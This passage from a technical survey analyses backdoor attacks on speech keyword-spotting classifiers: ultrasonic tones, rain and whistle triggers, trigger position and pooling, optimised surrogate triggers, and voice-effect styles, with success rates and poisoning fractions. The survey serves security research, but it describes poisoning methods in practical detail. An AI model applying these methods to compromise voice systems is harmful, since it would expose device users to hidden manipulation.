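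The attacker first chooses a short stretch of the recording to hold the trigger. They find a neuron in the network that this stretch strongly affects, then adjust the sound to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible. Because they don't have the training data, they construct an artificial input for each number that the network confidently classifies as that number. They then retrain the later layers on these inputs, with and without the trigger, until the neuron's response leads the network to output the target number. On a laptop, designing the speech trigger took 3 minutes, constructing the inputs almost 7 hours and retraining 21 minutes.

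The resulting trigger is a burst of background noise. When it filled 5 per cent of the recording, the attack success rate on the model's own dataset was 82.8 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. When it filled 15 per cent, the success rate was 100 per cent and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The longer trigger improved both figures, perhaps because it is easier to detect, so retraining has to distort the network less.

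The network reads spectrograms. To add the trigger, Liu and colleagues turned each spectrogram back into sound, added the noise and computed a new spectrogram, because drawing the trigger directly onto the spectrogram could change the content of the recording. The trigger was therefore a sound that someone could play, though the attacker must still control training. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper about defences, replicates an earlier speech backdoor, which suggests that such attacks don't depend on one team's set-up.

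### A tone at 21 kHz

Koffas and colleagues assumed a data-only attacker, who mixes the 21 kHz tone into a few Speech Commands clips and changes their labels. They ran one set of experiments on ten words (21,312 clips) with "off" as the target label, and another on all 30 words with "on" as the target. They trained three networks on MFCCs: a small convolutional network with about 285,000 weights, a large one with about 6 million, and an LSTM with about 181,000. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes the frames in order and carries information from one to the next. They ran each experiment 15 times to average out the randomness of training.

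When 200 training clips had a 20 ms tone in the middle, both convolutional networks almost always gave triggered clips the target label. Success rates that high could not show which triggers worked better, so the team then poisoned at most 80 clips for these two networks. Eighty clips are 0.59 per cent of the ten-word training set and 0.21 per cent of the 30-word set.

The attack success rate rose roughly linearly with the length of the tone. Tones of 250 ms or more had a high success rate even with 20 poisoned clips, while tones of 20 to 80 ms had a low success rate with 20 clips and a much higher one with 80. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to the number of frames the tone alters. With the usual 25 ms frames starting every 10 ms, a tone lasting $d$ milliseconds overlaps about $(d+25)/10$ frames, which also grows linearly with $d$.

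The same calculation explains why splitting the tone helped. The team cut some tones into five equal pieces and spread them over the clip. If the pieces are far enough apart, the number of frames they overlap is

$$5\cdot\frac{d/5+25}{10}=\frac{d+125}{10}$$

This is ten more than for an unbroken tone. Splitting a 20 ms tone raises the average number from 4.5 to 14.5, and splitting an 80 ms tone raises it from 10.5 to 20.5. The relative gain is largest for the shortest tones, which fits the results. Split tones clearly beat unbroken ones on the small convolutional network and the LSTM, but only at 20 ms on the large convolutional network.

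Spreading out a trigger doesn't always make an attack on images more effective. When Liu and colleagues attacked a face recogniser, a compact logo succeeded on 95.5 per cent of the original images, but a watermark spread over the whole picture succeeded on only 59.1 per cent. They attribute the difference to the network's pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The speech networks of Koffas and colleagues evidently recognised scattered triggers better, but the two attacks differ in too many ways to conclude that sound is the reason.

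The position of a long tone made no difference to the convolutional networks. Short tones worked best at the end of the clip for the LSTM and, by a small margin, at the beginning for the large convolutional network. For the small convolutional network, the middle was the worst position. This is surprising because, unless the software pads the recording, a 20 ms tone at the very start or end overlaps only two frames, fewer than a tone in the middle does.

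Koffas's master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (2021), reports an earlier experiment with seemingly different results. It used the same tone on the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Averaged over many models of one type, the success rate was 76.2 per cent with the tone at the beginning, 78.2 in the middle and 75.8 at the end. Individual models varied with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so the 2-point lead for the middle means little. Koffas also found no clear effect of duration in most settings. As an explanation, he suggests that MFCCs keep little information about time, but his frames were 11.6 ms apart, hardly more than the 10 ms in the later experiments. A likelier reason is that all his tones lasted at least 150 ms, and long tones are easy to learn wherever they occur.

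The attack succeeded less often on the LSTM than on the convolutional networks, even with up to 160 poisoned clips. The LSTM has an attention layer, which sets how much weight each frame gets. The team poisoned 200 clips with a 20 ms tone in the middle and found that this layer gave the tone no special weight.

Clean accuracy changed by about half a percentage point or less in most cases, and sometimes rose. The exception was the large convolutional network with 30 words. With 80 poisoned clips, its average accuracy fell from 95.1 to 93.5 per cent, and the spread between models widened from 0.5 to 3.6 points. Eighty wrong labels among about 37,000 are too few to make every model that much worse, so a few failed training runs probably pulled the average down.

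### An empty band

This success may not carry over to ordinary recordings. The converted clips had no speech above 8 kHz, so about a quarter of the 40 mel bands were empty in every clean clip, apart from faint noise left by the conversion. The tone falls in the highest of these bands, and in the thesis Koffas set its volume close to that of the speech. His plots of poisoned clips show a strong peak at 21 kHz.

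Let $z_f$ be the logarithm of the energy in the highest band in frame $f$. In a clean clip, $z_f$ stays near the noise floor from beginning to end. In a poisoned clip, it jumps wherever the tone is. For a threshold $\tau$ between the two levels, the rule

$$\max_f z_f>\tau$$

separates poisoned clips from clean ones without error, whatever the word, the speaker or the noise in the room. A network can learn this rule easily. It receives MFCCs and not band energies, but a weighted sum of the MFCCs recovers the energy in a band at least approximately, and weighted sums are what a convolutional filter computes. Pooling can then take the maximum over time.

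An empty band would also explain why cutting up the tone has so little effect. A frame that contains 4 ms of the tone instead of 20 ms has a fifth of the trigger's energy, which is 7 dB less. If the tone is, say, 60 dB above the conversion noise, the fragment is still 53 dB above it. In a band full of speech, losing 7 dB could make the trigger unnoticeable.

The ultrasonic attack reproduced the conditions of *BadNets*, which put a bright pixel in a corner of the image that was always dark, but only because the conversion had left the frequencies above 8 kHz empty. In a recording made at 44.1 kHz, those frequencies contain hiss from "s" sounds, room noise and microphone noise, all of which vary from clip to clip.

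This explanation is an inference from the conversion, and Koffas and colleagues didn't test it. Another possible explanation is that the network learned a click as well as the tone. A tone that starts abruptly spreads some energy over lower frequencies, and the team could hear a faint click when they played poisoned clips very loudly. Experiments with other sampling rates and other sounds help decide between these explanations.

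### Rain, whistles and birdsong

Xin and colleagues wanted a trigger that wouldn't seem out of place, so they used rain, a whistle and a bird call. They compared these with random noise and the 21 kHz tone. In the main comparison, they poisoned 5 per cent of the training set, and each trigger lasted as long as the clip. The table shows the results for ten words from Speech Commands. Without poisoning, the convolutional network was 92.8 per cent accurate and the LSTM 92.9 per cent.

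| Trigger | Convolutional: attack success (%) | Convolutional: clean accuracy (%) | LSTM: attack success (%) | LSTM: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 99.2 | 92.2 | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Whistle | 99.9 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Bird call | 99.4 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 91.2 |
| Random noise | 100.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| 21 kHz tone | 14.6 | 90.9 | 2.5 | 89.5 |

The tone failed because Xin and colleagues left the clips at a 16 kHz sampling rate, which is too low to represent it. The convolutional network's clean accuracy still fell by 1.9 percentage points, more than with any other trigger. Presumably the tone was lost, leaving about 1,000 mislabeled clips with no trigger to set them apart. The failure is also evidence against the click, since part of a click would survive at 16 kHz.

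The team tested the same five triggers on a second dataset, recordings of people eating 20 kinds of food, and the tone succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. The paper gives the sampling rate of Speech Commands as 44.1 kHz in the description of the set-up but as 16 kHz in the discussion of the results, which agrees with Warden. The set-up description gives 16 kHz for the eating sounds, so it probably has the two figures the wrong way round. If so, the eating sounds were sampled at 44.1 kHz and could contain real sound above 8 kHz, so the tone can work without an empty band when it lasts for the whole recording and the attacker poisons 5 per cent of the data.

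Rain, whistles and bird calls did no better than random noise, so being natural doesn't make a trigger easier to learn. Xin and colleagues say the advantage of natural sounds is that a real shower or bird could set off the backdoor without the attacker having to play anything. The results in the table don't test this, because the procedure adds the same recording of rain to every poisoned clip and test clip, starting at the first sample. A different shower might not activate the backdoor. Only a separate test, with speakers recorded among live cicadas, involved sounds that vary naturally. If any rain did activate the backdoor, every user caught in a shower would set it off, and someone might investigate. The team acknowledges that common sounds activate the backdoor more easily but also make it easier to detect.

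They used rain to test how many clips must be poisoned and how short and quiet the trigger can be. With 2 per cent of the training clips poisoned, the success rate was above 90 per cent on both networks, and with 5 per cent it was close to 100. The success rate was still above 90 per cent when they shortened the rain to 0.1 seconds. When they mixed the rain in at a tenth of its original amplitude, the attack succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, presumably because the rain still stood out in the gaps in the speech. It isn't clear how quiet the rain was compared with the speech, since its amplitude is given relative to the original rain recording.

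Rain needed much more poisoning than the ultrasonic tone. A success rate above 90 per cent on both networks required a full second of rain in 2 per cent of the clips, whereas Koffas and colleagues got high success rates from long tones in 20 clips, about 0.05 per cent of their 30-word training set. They had also used the convolutional network from the rain experiments. The difference could come from the empty band or from the trigger being a pure tone, which is much more regular than rain.

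### The same attack on images, text, sound and graphs

A test with a lower-frequency tone helps to separate these two possibilities. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) kept the Speech Commands clips at their 16 kHz sampling rate and added a 7 kHz tone lasting 20 to 80 ms. The tone is high-pitched but audible, and speech also has energy around that frequency, particularly in "s". The convolutional network still learned the tone almost perfectly from 100 poisoned clips, or 0.7 per cent of the ten-word training set. With 30 words, the success rate was close to 100 per cent in most cases.

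A short, steady tone is therefore easy to learn even in a band that speech uses. The 21 kHz tone may have been even easier to learn because its band was empty. Measuring that effect would require training the same networks on both tones with equal numbers of poisoned clips, which neither experiment did.

Koffas and colleagues ran the 7 kHz experiment mainly to compare speech with other kinds of data. They also attacked classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR10), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), film reviews, news articles and graphs, which are networks of linked points such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite each other. For images, text and speech, they ran each attack both with changed labels and with correct ones.

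| Data | Trigger | Effect of a larger trigger | Effect of position | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Square of 4×4 to 12×12 pixels | Higher success in almost all cases | Small | Worked much better on CIFAR10 than on Fashion-MNIST |
| Text | One to four words | Higher success in most cases | Depended on the network | Worked better on film reviews than on news |
| Speech | 7 kHz tone of 20 to 80 ms | Higher success in almost all cases | None for the convolutional network; end best for the LSTM | Failed |
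| Graphs | Added group of linked points, or altered properties of points | Rise up to five points, then a slight fall; no clear effect for properties | Not meaningful, or negligible | Not tested |

Larger triggers are easier for a network to learn in both images and speech because they change more of its input. The trigger sizes were roughly comparable, with squares covering about 2 to 14 per cent of a CIFAR10 picture and tones 2 to 8 per cent of a clip. Graph data follow the pattern less closely, but Koffas and colleagues warn that the differences there are too small for general conclusions.

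The amount of poisoning affected the attack's success most in every kind of data. When the attacker also changed the labels, the attack on both image datasets always succeeded once 300 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.6 per cent, were poisoned. The convolutional speech network needed about 0.7 per cent. This similarity supports the view that speech classifiers are about as easy to poison as image classifiers when the trigger is simple and stays in one place.

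The effect of position depends more on the network than on the kind of data. A convolutional filter scans the whole input, so it can detect a square anywhere in a picture or a tone anywhere in a clip. An LSTM processes the clip in order, and in both sets of tone experiments it was easiest to backdoor with a tone at the end. Koffas and colleagues suspect this is because many words in Speech Commands fall in the second half of the clip, which leads the network to give that part more weight. A finding that position doesn't matter in image attacks on convolutional networks therefore shouldn't be expected to hold for an LSTM.

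The clean-label attack failed on both speech networks, with ten words and with 30. Only the longest tones raised the success rate slightly, on the convolutional network with 30 words. By contrast, Xin and colleagues reported a clean-label success rate above 90 per cent on their convolutional network when they added the sound of rain to 5 per cent of the training clips, though their LSTM needed rain in more of the clips.

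The length of the trigger probably explains this disagreement better than the number of poisoned clips does. A clean-label attacker can only alter clips of the target word. In the tone experiments, 547 poisoned clips would be about 44 per cent of the target word's clips if all 30 words were equally common. The 1,000 clips with rain would be about half of the clips for one of ten words. Both attackers therefore altered a similar share of the target word's clips, but the rain lasted a full second and the tone at most 80 ms. Koffas and colleagues suggest that a longer tone might work without more poisoning. At five clips per volunteer, the rate for "stop" in Warden's collection, an attacker would need 200 people to contribute 1,000 poisoned clips.

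The results for images and text suggest why clean-label poisoning is so hard in keyword spotting. News articles are full of words that reveal their topic, while a long film review may contain only a few that reveal the writer's opinion. Koffas and colleagues argue that a trigger has to compete with such features, so it works better when there are few of them. For CIFAR10, they point instead to colour, which lets the square trigger carry more information than in the greyscale clothing images.

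The accuracy of the clean models fits the idea of competition. The clean-label attack did better on CIFAR10, where clean models were 85 to 90 per cent accurate, than on Fashion-MNIST, where they were almost 94 per cent accurate. It also did better on film reviews (84 to 87 per cent) than on news (90 to 91 per cent). The convolutional speech network was about 95 per cent accurate without any trigger, so learning one would have helped little. The LSTM fits less well, because the attack failed there too even though the network was only about 90 per cent accurate. However, the LSTM also resisted short tones when the attacker changed the labels.

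## Dataset experiments in which the trigger moves in time

Someone who plays a trigger near a live microphone can't choose exactly where in the recording it will fall. The experiments with tones and rain avoided this problem by putting the trigger at the same position in the training and test clips. In his master's thesis, Koffas also tested triggers whose position differed between training and test clips.

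He poisoned 100 clips, or 1.83 per cent of the training set, with a 21 kHz tone lasting 0.15 seconds. With an ordinary convolutional network, the success rate was high only when the tone was in the same position as in the poisoned training clips. When those clips had the tone at the end, the attack succeeded on 8.5 per cent of test clips with the tone in the middle. When they had it at the beginning, the figure was 3.1 per cent. A model without a backdoor might produce the target word about that often. With four possible words, a model that misclassifies 10 per cent of clips and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong words outputs each of them about 3 per cent of the time.

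The low figures are unlikely to result from using only 100 examples, because the high success rate at the original position shows that the network had learned to detect the tone there.

Moving a trigger changes when it occurs and may also make it overlap the word, so that the speech alters its effect on the features. The thesis helps to separate these two effects. Koffas's tone was in a frequency band where the clips had no speech, so it changed the features by about the same amount wherever it occurred. The attack still failed when the tone moved, so a change of position is enough to defeat the backdoor even if the trigger stays the same.

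### Why a convolutional network can learn the position

The filters of a convolutional network scan the whole clip, so a filter that responds to a chirp at the beginning also responds to one at the end. The effect of that response depends on the layers that follow. Let $h_{t,c}$ be the response of filter $c$ at time step $t$, after the last convolution. Many networks flatten this grid into one long list and give every entry its own weight:

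$$z_k=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c} W_{k,t,c}\,h_{t,c}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for label $k$. During training, each weight changes in proportion to this gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{k,t,c}}=(p_k-y_k)\,h_{t,c}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the label in the file and 0 for all others. If the chirp always occurs at the first time step, the filter that detects it responds only there. Training then connects the chirp to the target label through the weights for that step, and the weights for later steps learn nothing about it. Adding more poisoned clips with the chirp in the same place doesn't change this. Real networks often have another layer between the list and the scores, but the argument also applies to the weights of that layer.

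Global average pooling replaces the long list with the average response of each filter:

$$z_k=\sum_{c} V_{k,c}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,c}\right)$$

Each filter now has one weight per label for the whole clip. Moving the chirp changes which terms in the inner sum are large but leaves the sum about the same, as long as the whole chirp stays inside the clip and the speech doesn't interfere. A network that learns the chirp at one position should therefore recognise it at any other.

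Averaging weakens short triggers, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. With the usual frame length and spacing, a 0.15-second sound overlaps about 17 of the 98 frames in a clip. If a filter responds only to that sound, its average response is less than a fifth of its peak.

### Tests with and without pooling

In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) tested this idea on Speech Commands with a 0.15-second, 7 kHz tone. They built two convolutional networks, each in a flattened and a pooled version. They put the tone at the beginning, middle or end of the poisoned clips, then tested the networks with the tone at different positions. They ran each experiment ten times. The accuracies in the table are for models trained on clean data.

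| Network | Words | Clean accuracy, flattened → pooled (%) | Effect of pooling on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 95.6 → 96.2 | Tone worked at every position tested, not only the trained one |
| Large | 30 | 94.8 → 95.6 | Tone worked at every position tested, not only the trained one |
| Small | 10 | 90.3 → 91.4 | Success fell at the trained position but generally rose at others |
| Small | 30 | 88.1 → 85.8 | Attack failed even at the trained position |

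The large network behaved as the equations predict. Whether a keyword spotter learns the position of a trigger depends heavily on its architecture, so the failure of moved triggers in flattened networks doesn't generalize to all speech models. An attacker who can only alter the data doesn't know whether the victim's network uses pooling. Victims have good reasons to use it, since in the large network it removed about 3 million weights, half the total, and slightly improved accuracy.

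Pooling cut the number of weights in the small network from about 322,000 to 26,000. Koffas and colleagues think the remaining network was too small to learn anything from a few poisoned clips. Averaging also weakens short triggers, which may have contributed.

The pooled network in the thesis was less consistent than the large one. When the tone was moved to the middle from the end or the beginning, the attack succeeded 60.5 and 64.9 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 8.5 and 3.1 per cent without pooling. Koffas also took networks that had learned an unbroken tone and tested them with one cut into pieces and scattered over the clip. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time with pooling. Without pooling, it still succeeded between 32 and 52 per cent of the time, probably because some pieces overlapped the position the network had learned.

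An experiment on film reviews suggests that taking the maximum might expose a network more than taking the average. In one text network, each filter passed on only its strongest response anywhere in the review. A five-word trigger worked at any position in this network, with or without average pooling. Position also made almost no difference in other text networks with average pooling, but the attack succeeded at most 65 per cent of the time in normal training. Its success rate reached 85 per cent when Koffas and colleagues continued training after the error on held-out data had begun to rise. A maximum doesn't shrink when a trigger is short, which may explain why the first network was more vulnerable. The speech experiments didn't include a network that takes the maximum over the whole clip.

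### Recurrent networks, attention and transformers

All the pooling experiments used convolutional networks. No one seems to have published a test in which a recurrent, attention-based or transformer keyword spotter is trained with the trigger at one position and then tested with it at another. These models' designs suggest some predictions.

A recurrent network applies the same weights to every frame, so it should be able to detect a trigger anywhere in a clip, but it also has to retain that information until the clip ends. LSTMs were easiest to backdoor with a tone at the end. A backdoor learned from late tones might therefore fail on early ones, while one learned from early tones might be less affected when the tone moves later.

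An attention layer computes a weighted average of the frames. If the weights depend only on what each frame contains, the layer should tolerate movement of the trigger much as average pooling does. A transformer lets every frame exchange information with every other, and designers usually add a code for each frame's position. The network can use that code to tie a trigger to a particular time, though it might not learn to do so.

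The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who optimised their spectrogram trigger to tolerate different speech and starting times. The attack succeeded more than 98.2 per cent of the time in digital tests, and one of the networks was recurrent. Since they designed the trigger to tolerate movement, this result doesn't show how an LSTM would respond if a trigger that had always been in the same place were moved.

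### Moved triggers also fail in images

Backdoor attacks on image classifiers also weaken when the trigger moves. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues put a 3-by-3-pixel square in a corner of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Moving the square two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) had already reported that attacks are sensitive to the trigger's location.

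Li and colleagues also flipped whole pictures from left to right, which moves the square to the opposite side. The attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 1.1 per cent on the VGG-19 network and 0.8 per cent on ResNet-34, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A flip also mirrors the pattern inside the square, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of location. In another attack, flipping the picture left the symmetrical trigger unchanged, and the success rate stayed at about 96 per cent on VGG-19 and 99 per cent on ResNet-34.

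*SFIBA* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a moved trigger can't activate a backdoor in an image classifier. It measures the similarity between a new image $x$ and a training image $x_i$ as

$$K(x,x_i)=e^{-2\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

which falls as the pixels become more different, at a rate set by $\gamma$. A moved trigger makes an image less similar to the poisoned training images in two ways: the trigger is missing from the old location, and it covers ordinary pixels at the new one. The argument is sound for a classifier that compares images pixel by pixel. It doesn't apply to a network that scans for patterns and then averages over positions, and the large pooled speech network is a counterexample to any general version of the claim.

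But pooling helped much less in images. Koffas and colleagues poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, or 0.2 per cent, with an 8-by-8-pixel square. Even with pooling, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time only when the square stayed where it had been in training. Pooling raised the success rate to about 33 per cent in three of the other cases, and poisoning many more pictures raised it little further.

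They suggest that a deep convolutional network has already discarded spatial information before the pooling layer. This explanation is puzzling, because a network with no information about position ought to recognise the square anywhere. It seems more likely that information about position survives in the filter responses. *SoK* (2023), a systematic study of triggers in image classification, also concludes that convolutional networks sometimes use the absolute location of a trigger.

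The layer sizes in Koffas's thesis show how this could happen. In the image network, each value in the last grid depends on a region of 36 by 36 pixels, which is larger than the picture. The space outside the picture is filled with zeros, so a filter can learn to detect a square next to the border rather than a square anywhere. In the speech network with the 21 kHz tone, each value depends on 21 of the 87 frames, and the convolutions add no zeros at the ends, so most values contain no information about how far they are from the start of the clip. Averaging the values can remove information about position only if the individual values don't already contain it. This explanation is inferred from the published layer sizes, and testing it would require varying the region size and the zero-filling separately.

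If this explanation is correct, the contrast between pooled speech networks and image networks comes from their design rather than the kind of data. A deeper keyword spotter, in which each value depends on the whole clip, might learn a trigger's position even with pooling.

### Training on many positions

An attacker can also vary the position of the trigger during training. Li and colleagues randomly flipped the poisoned pictures, shrank them and placed them within a blank border. The simple square trigger then succeeded 100 per cent of the time after every flip or change of size they tested. *Explainability Matters* (2021) reports a success rate of at least 96.3 per cent on medical images after training with the trigger at random locations.

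Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers*, combined random positions with two other measures. Schematically, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poison}}}\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_\tau),y_t\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poison}}}d\big(g_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{in}}),\,g_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{out}})\big)$$

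Here $\delta$ is the trigger sound and $\delta_\tau$ is the same sound starting at time $\tau$. The first sum keeps the model accurate on clean clips. The second averages the usual backdoor loss over random starting times ($\mathbb{E}_\tau$), which trains the model to output the target label wherever the trigger occurs.

The third sum is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The function $g_\theta$ gives the model's internal representation of a clip, and $d$ measures the difference between two representations. One clip has the trigger during speech ($\delta_{\text{in}}$), and the other has it outside speech ($\delta_{\text{out}}$). The penalty makes their representations more alike, so that later layers can treat both clips the same way.

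The attacker minimises over both the model's weights $\theta$ and the trigger $\delta$, so the model learns to recognise the trigger while the trigger becomes easier to recognise. The attacker must control training to do this, because someone who only supplies recordings can't adjust the weights or add a penalty to the loss.

Placing the trigger at random positions may also require more poisoned clips, because a flattened network has to learn the trigger separately for each time step. The last grid in the flattened version of Koffas's speech network has ten time steps, so 100 clips with randomly placed triggers provide only about ten examples per step. Koffas and colleagues report that an earlier attack on images with varying triggers poisoned about 30 per cent of the training data.

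Shi and colleagues report an average success rate of more than 99 per cent in digital tests on speech commands and speaker recognition, and a similar average when they played the trigger through loudspeakers. An attacker who controls training can therefore overcome changes in the trigger's position. The averages don't separate the effects of each measure, though, and random positions alone might have been enough for some networks.

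An attacker needs access only to the training files to place triggers at random positions. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* describes an attack that inserts 220-millisecond clicks this way and changes the labels. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes a more limited attacker, who can alter clips of the target word but has no other part of the training set and doesn't know the victim's network.

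The attacker collects a separate set of recordings and uses it to train a surrogate model that stands in for the victim's. They then optimise the trigger so that the surrogate outputs the target label when it is added at different positions in a clip. They limit the trigger's loudness, and also its length, since a sound that fills the clip can't move within it. Finally, the attacker mixes the trigger into clips of the target word at varying positions and leaves the labels unchanged.

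In digital tests on four models and two datasets, Lan and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time in most cases, with little effect on clean accuracy. The result is notable because short tones failed completely in clean-label attacks on Speech Commands. Lan and colleagues argue that a network can connect an optimised trigger with the target label more easily than a sound chosen in advance. The attack depends on the victim's network responding to the trigger much as the surrogate does. The results suggest that it often will, so an attacker can make the trigger's position flexible without controlling training.

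### Timing and overlap in live speech

In both images and audio, a trigger can fail when it is moved from its training position, and training with triggers at random positions can prevent this. Audio differs from images in how much control the attacker has and in how movement affects the trigger.

Lan and colleagues point out that an attacker playing a sound near a live speaker doesn't know when that person will begin to talk. The trigger may come before, during or after the word, and the device's software determines where the recording starts. Image attackers have more control over the trigger's position. An attacker who submits an image file can choose the exact pixels, and one who puts a sticker on a road sign can see the sign and choose where the sticker goes, though the camera's distance and angle vary. When Li and colleagues photographed printed pictures from near and far, the ordinary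 attack failed on the samples they tried, but the version with random transformations worked.

Moving an audio trigger also changes its effect on the features, because the added sound mixes with the speech and stands out far more in a pause than under a vowel. A backdoor that works at any position must recognise the trigger in many forms, so Shi and colleagues added a penalty for representing triggers inside speech differently from those outside it. An opaque patch on an image avoids this problem because it covers the pixels beneath it.

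Live audio might sometimes help an attacker whose trigger works at only one position. Many keyword spotters classify a continuous stream in overlapping one-second windows, so a chirp appears near the end of one window and closer to the beginning of each later one. If a new window starts every 20 milliseconds, one of them will have the chirp within 10 milliseconds of the trained position, and the backdoor may respond in that window. Devices often combine the outputs of several windows before they act, which could cancel a single wrong result. The experiments with fixed and moved triggers used separate clips, so they don't show how often a fixed-position backdoor would succeed on a stream.

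An attacker could avoid having to time the trigger by changing the whole clip. *PBSM* (2022) raises the pitch of the entire recording as part of its trigger and reports that this works well on LSTMs, which are difficult to attack with short ultrasonic tones. Lan and colleagues object that such attacks need the victim's speech in advance and are therefore impractical against someone talking live.

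## Dataset experiments that alter the voice instead of adding a sound

A tone, a recording of rain or a click is something that an attacker adds to a clip. In *Going in Style*, Koffas and colleagues asked whether a trigger could describe what the clip is instead of something it has. They write an additive trigger as

$$F(x)=x+\varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the clean clip and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed pattern, and the alternative as

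$$F(x)=S(x)$$

where $S$ transforms the whole clip, for example by raising its pitch. A transformation that changes the speech itself, such as its pitch, rhythm or timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch), is a voice-transformation trigger. Poisoned clips with an additive trigger all contain the same sound. Clips with a voice-transformation trigger share only the operation, which changes each waveform differently.

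### No position to align

Let $D$ be an operation that delays a recording. Raising the pitch of delayed speech gives the same result as delaying speech whose pitch has already been raised:

$$S(Dx)=D\,S(x)$$

If the speaker starts late but an added trigger sound doesn't, the clip is $Dx+\varepsilon$, and the trigger falls on a different part of the word than it did in training. A pitch change stays aligned with the word because it is applied to the speech itself.

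This also helps during training, because a network that flattens its features learns a short tone only at the time steps where it occurs. A change of pitch affects every frame that contains voice, so a single poisoned clip trains the weights for many time steps.

The attacker still has to make the transformation strong enough at test time. Xiong and colleagues tested this with their all-pass filter, which consisted of ten identical sections in series during training. The attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with 14 sections at test time, but success fell to 94.4 per cent with eight sections, 67.9 per cent with six and 16.6 per cent with four. The pitch, voice and rhythm experiments below did not test such a mismatch between training and test strength.

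A voice-transformation trigger can also occur naturally. No clip in Speech Commands contains a 21 kHz tone, but many people have high voices or talk fast, and their correctly labeled clips contradict the rule the attacker wants the network to learn. Koffas and colleagues therefore chose transformations that were unlikely to occur in the training data.

A voice-altering trigger has a clearer use in speaker recognition than in keyword spotting, because an altered recording of anyone's voice can pass as the target speaker. In keyword spotting, someone who can play an altered recording of "stop" so that the device detects "go" could usually play "go" instead. The backdoor is useful there mainly to an attacker who can alter other people's speech in software before it reaches the model, or who needs bystanders to hear a harmless word. The experiments transform the test clips in software, so they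 don't address what an attacker would gain in practice.

### Six combinations of guitar effects

JingleBack, an attack by Koffas and colleagues, depends on a network being able to learn a style. As evidence that it can, they cite image research in which convolutional networks classified a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. They built six styles from ready-made electric guitar effects, which are easier to use than a trained generative model.

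The attack assumes that the attacker can change only the training data. The experiments used all 30 words of the first release of Speech Commands, with "yes" as the target label and MFCCs as the features. The team tested the two convolutional networks and the LSTM from the ultrasonic experiments at three poisoning rates of up to 1 per cent, both with changed labels and with correct ones. They repeated each configuration four times and trained 432 poisoned models and 12 clean ones in total.

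| Style | Effects | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pitch raised by 10 semitones | Clean-label attack did better than with style 4; clean models misclassified about 70% of clips |
| 1 | Distortion | Always less effective than style 3 |
| 2 | Chorus (a slightly late copy of the sound) | Over 50% success with 0.1% poisoned, on the large convolutional network |
| 3 | Raised pitch, distortion and chorus | As style 2; clean-label attack effective; clean models misclassified about 70% of clips |
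| 4 | Chorus, distortion and reverberation | Clean-label attack did worse than with style 0 |
| 5 | Louder volume, removal of low frequencies, and a phaser (a filter that moves over time) | Over 50% success with 0.1% poisoned, on both convolutional networks; clean-label attack effective; clean models misclassified 43–70% of clips |

The highest attack success rate was 96 per cent. The results at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent come from attacks that changed the labels, and that rate is only about 40 clips if the team used the whole first release. The large convolutional network was the most accurate on clean speech and also the easiest to backdoor. On clean clips, poisoning lowered the models' F1 score, which combines missed words and false detections, by only 0.24 percentage points on average. The drop exceeded 2 points in 23 of the 432 models and reached 4.87 in the worst.

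Adding more effects didn't necessarily help. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on how far an effect moves a clip's features, and that a simple pitch change can move MFCCs further than several effects together. Their formula for the chorus adds one copy of the clip at a fixed delay of a few milliseconds, so the effect is a fixed filter. Mean normalisation should therefore remove most of that trigger, but much less of a pitch change, which moves energy to other frequencies.

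The paper's pitch formula mistakenly multiplies the voice's fundamental frequency by $e^{n/12}$ for a rise of $n$ semitones. The factor should be $2^{n/12}$, because twelve semitones make an octave, which doubles the frequency. For a rise of ten semitones, the correct factor is $2^{10/12}\approx1.78$, but the printed formula gives 2.30, which is a rise of more than 14 semitones. The mistake probably didn't affect the experiment, since the effects came from existing software.

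#### What the effects did to clean models

Koffas and colleagues also tested the altered clips on unpoisoned models. Styles 0 and 3 caused errors on about 70 per cent of clips on average. With style 5, the error rate was 42.8 per cent on the large convolutional network, 50.7 on the LSTM and 70.2 on the small convolutional network. An attacker who only wants the device to fail may therefore not need a backdoor.

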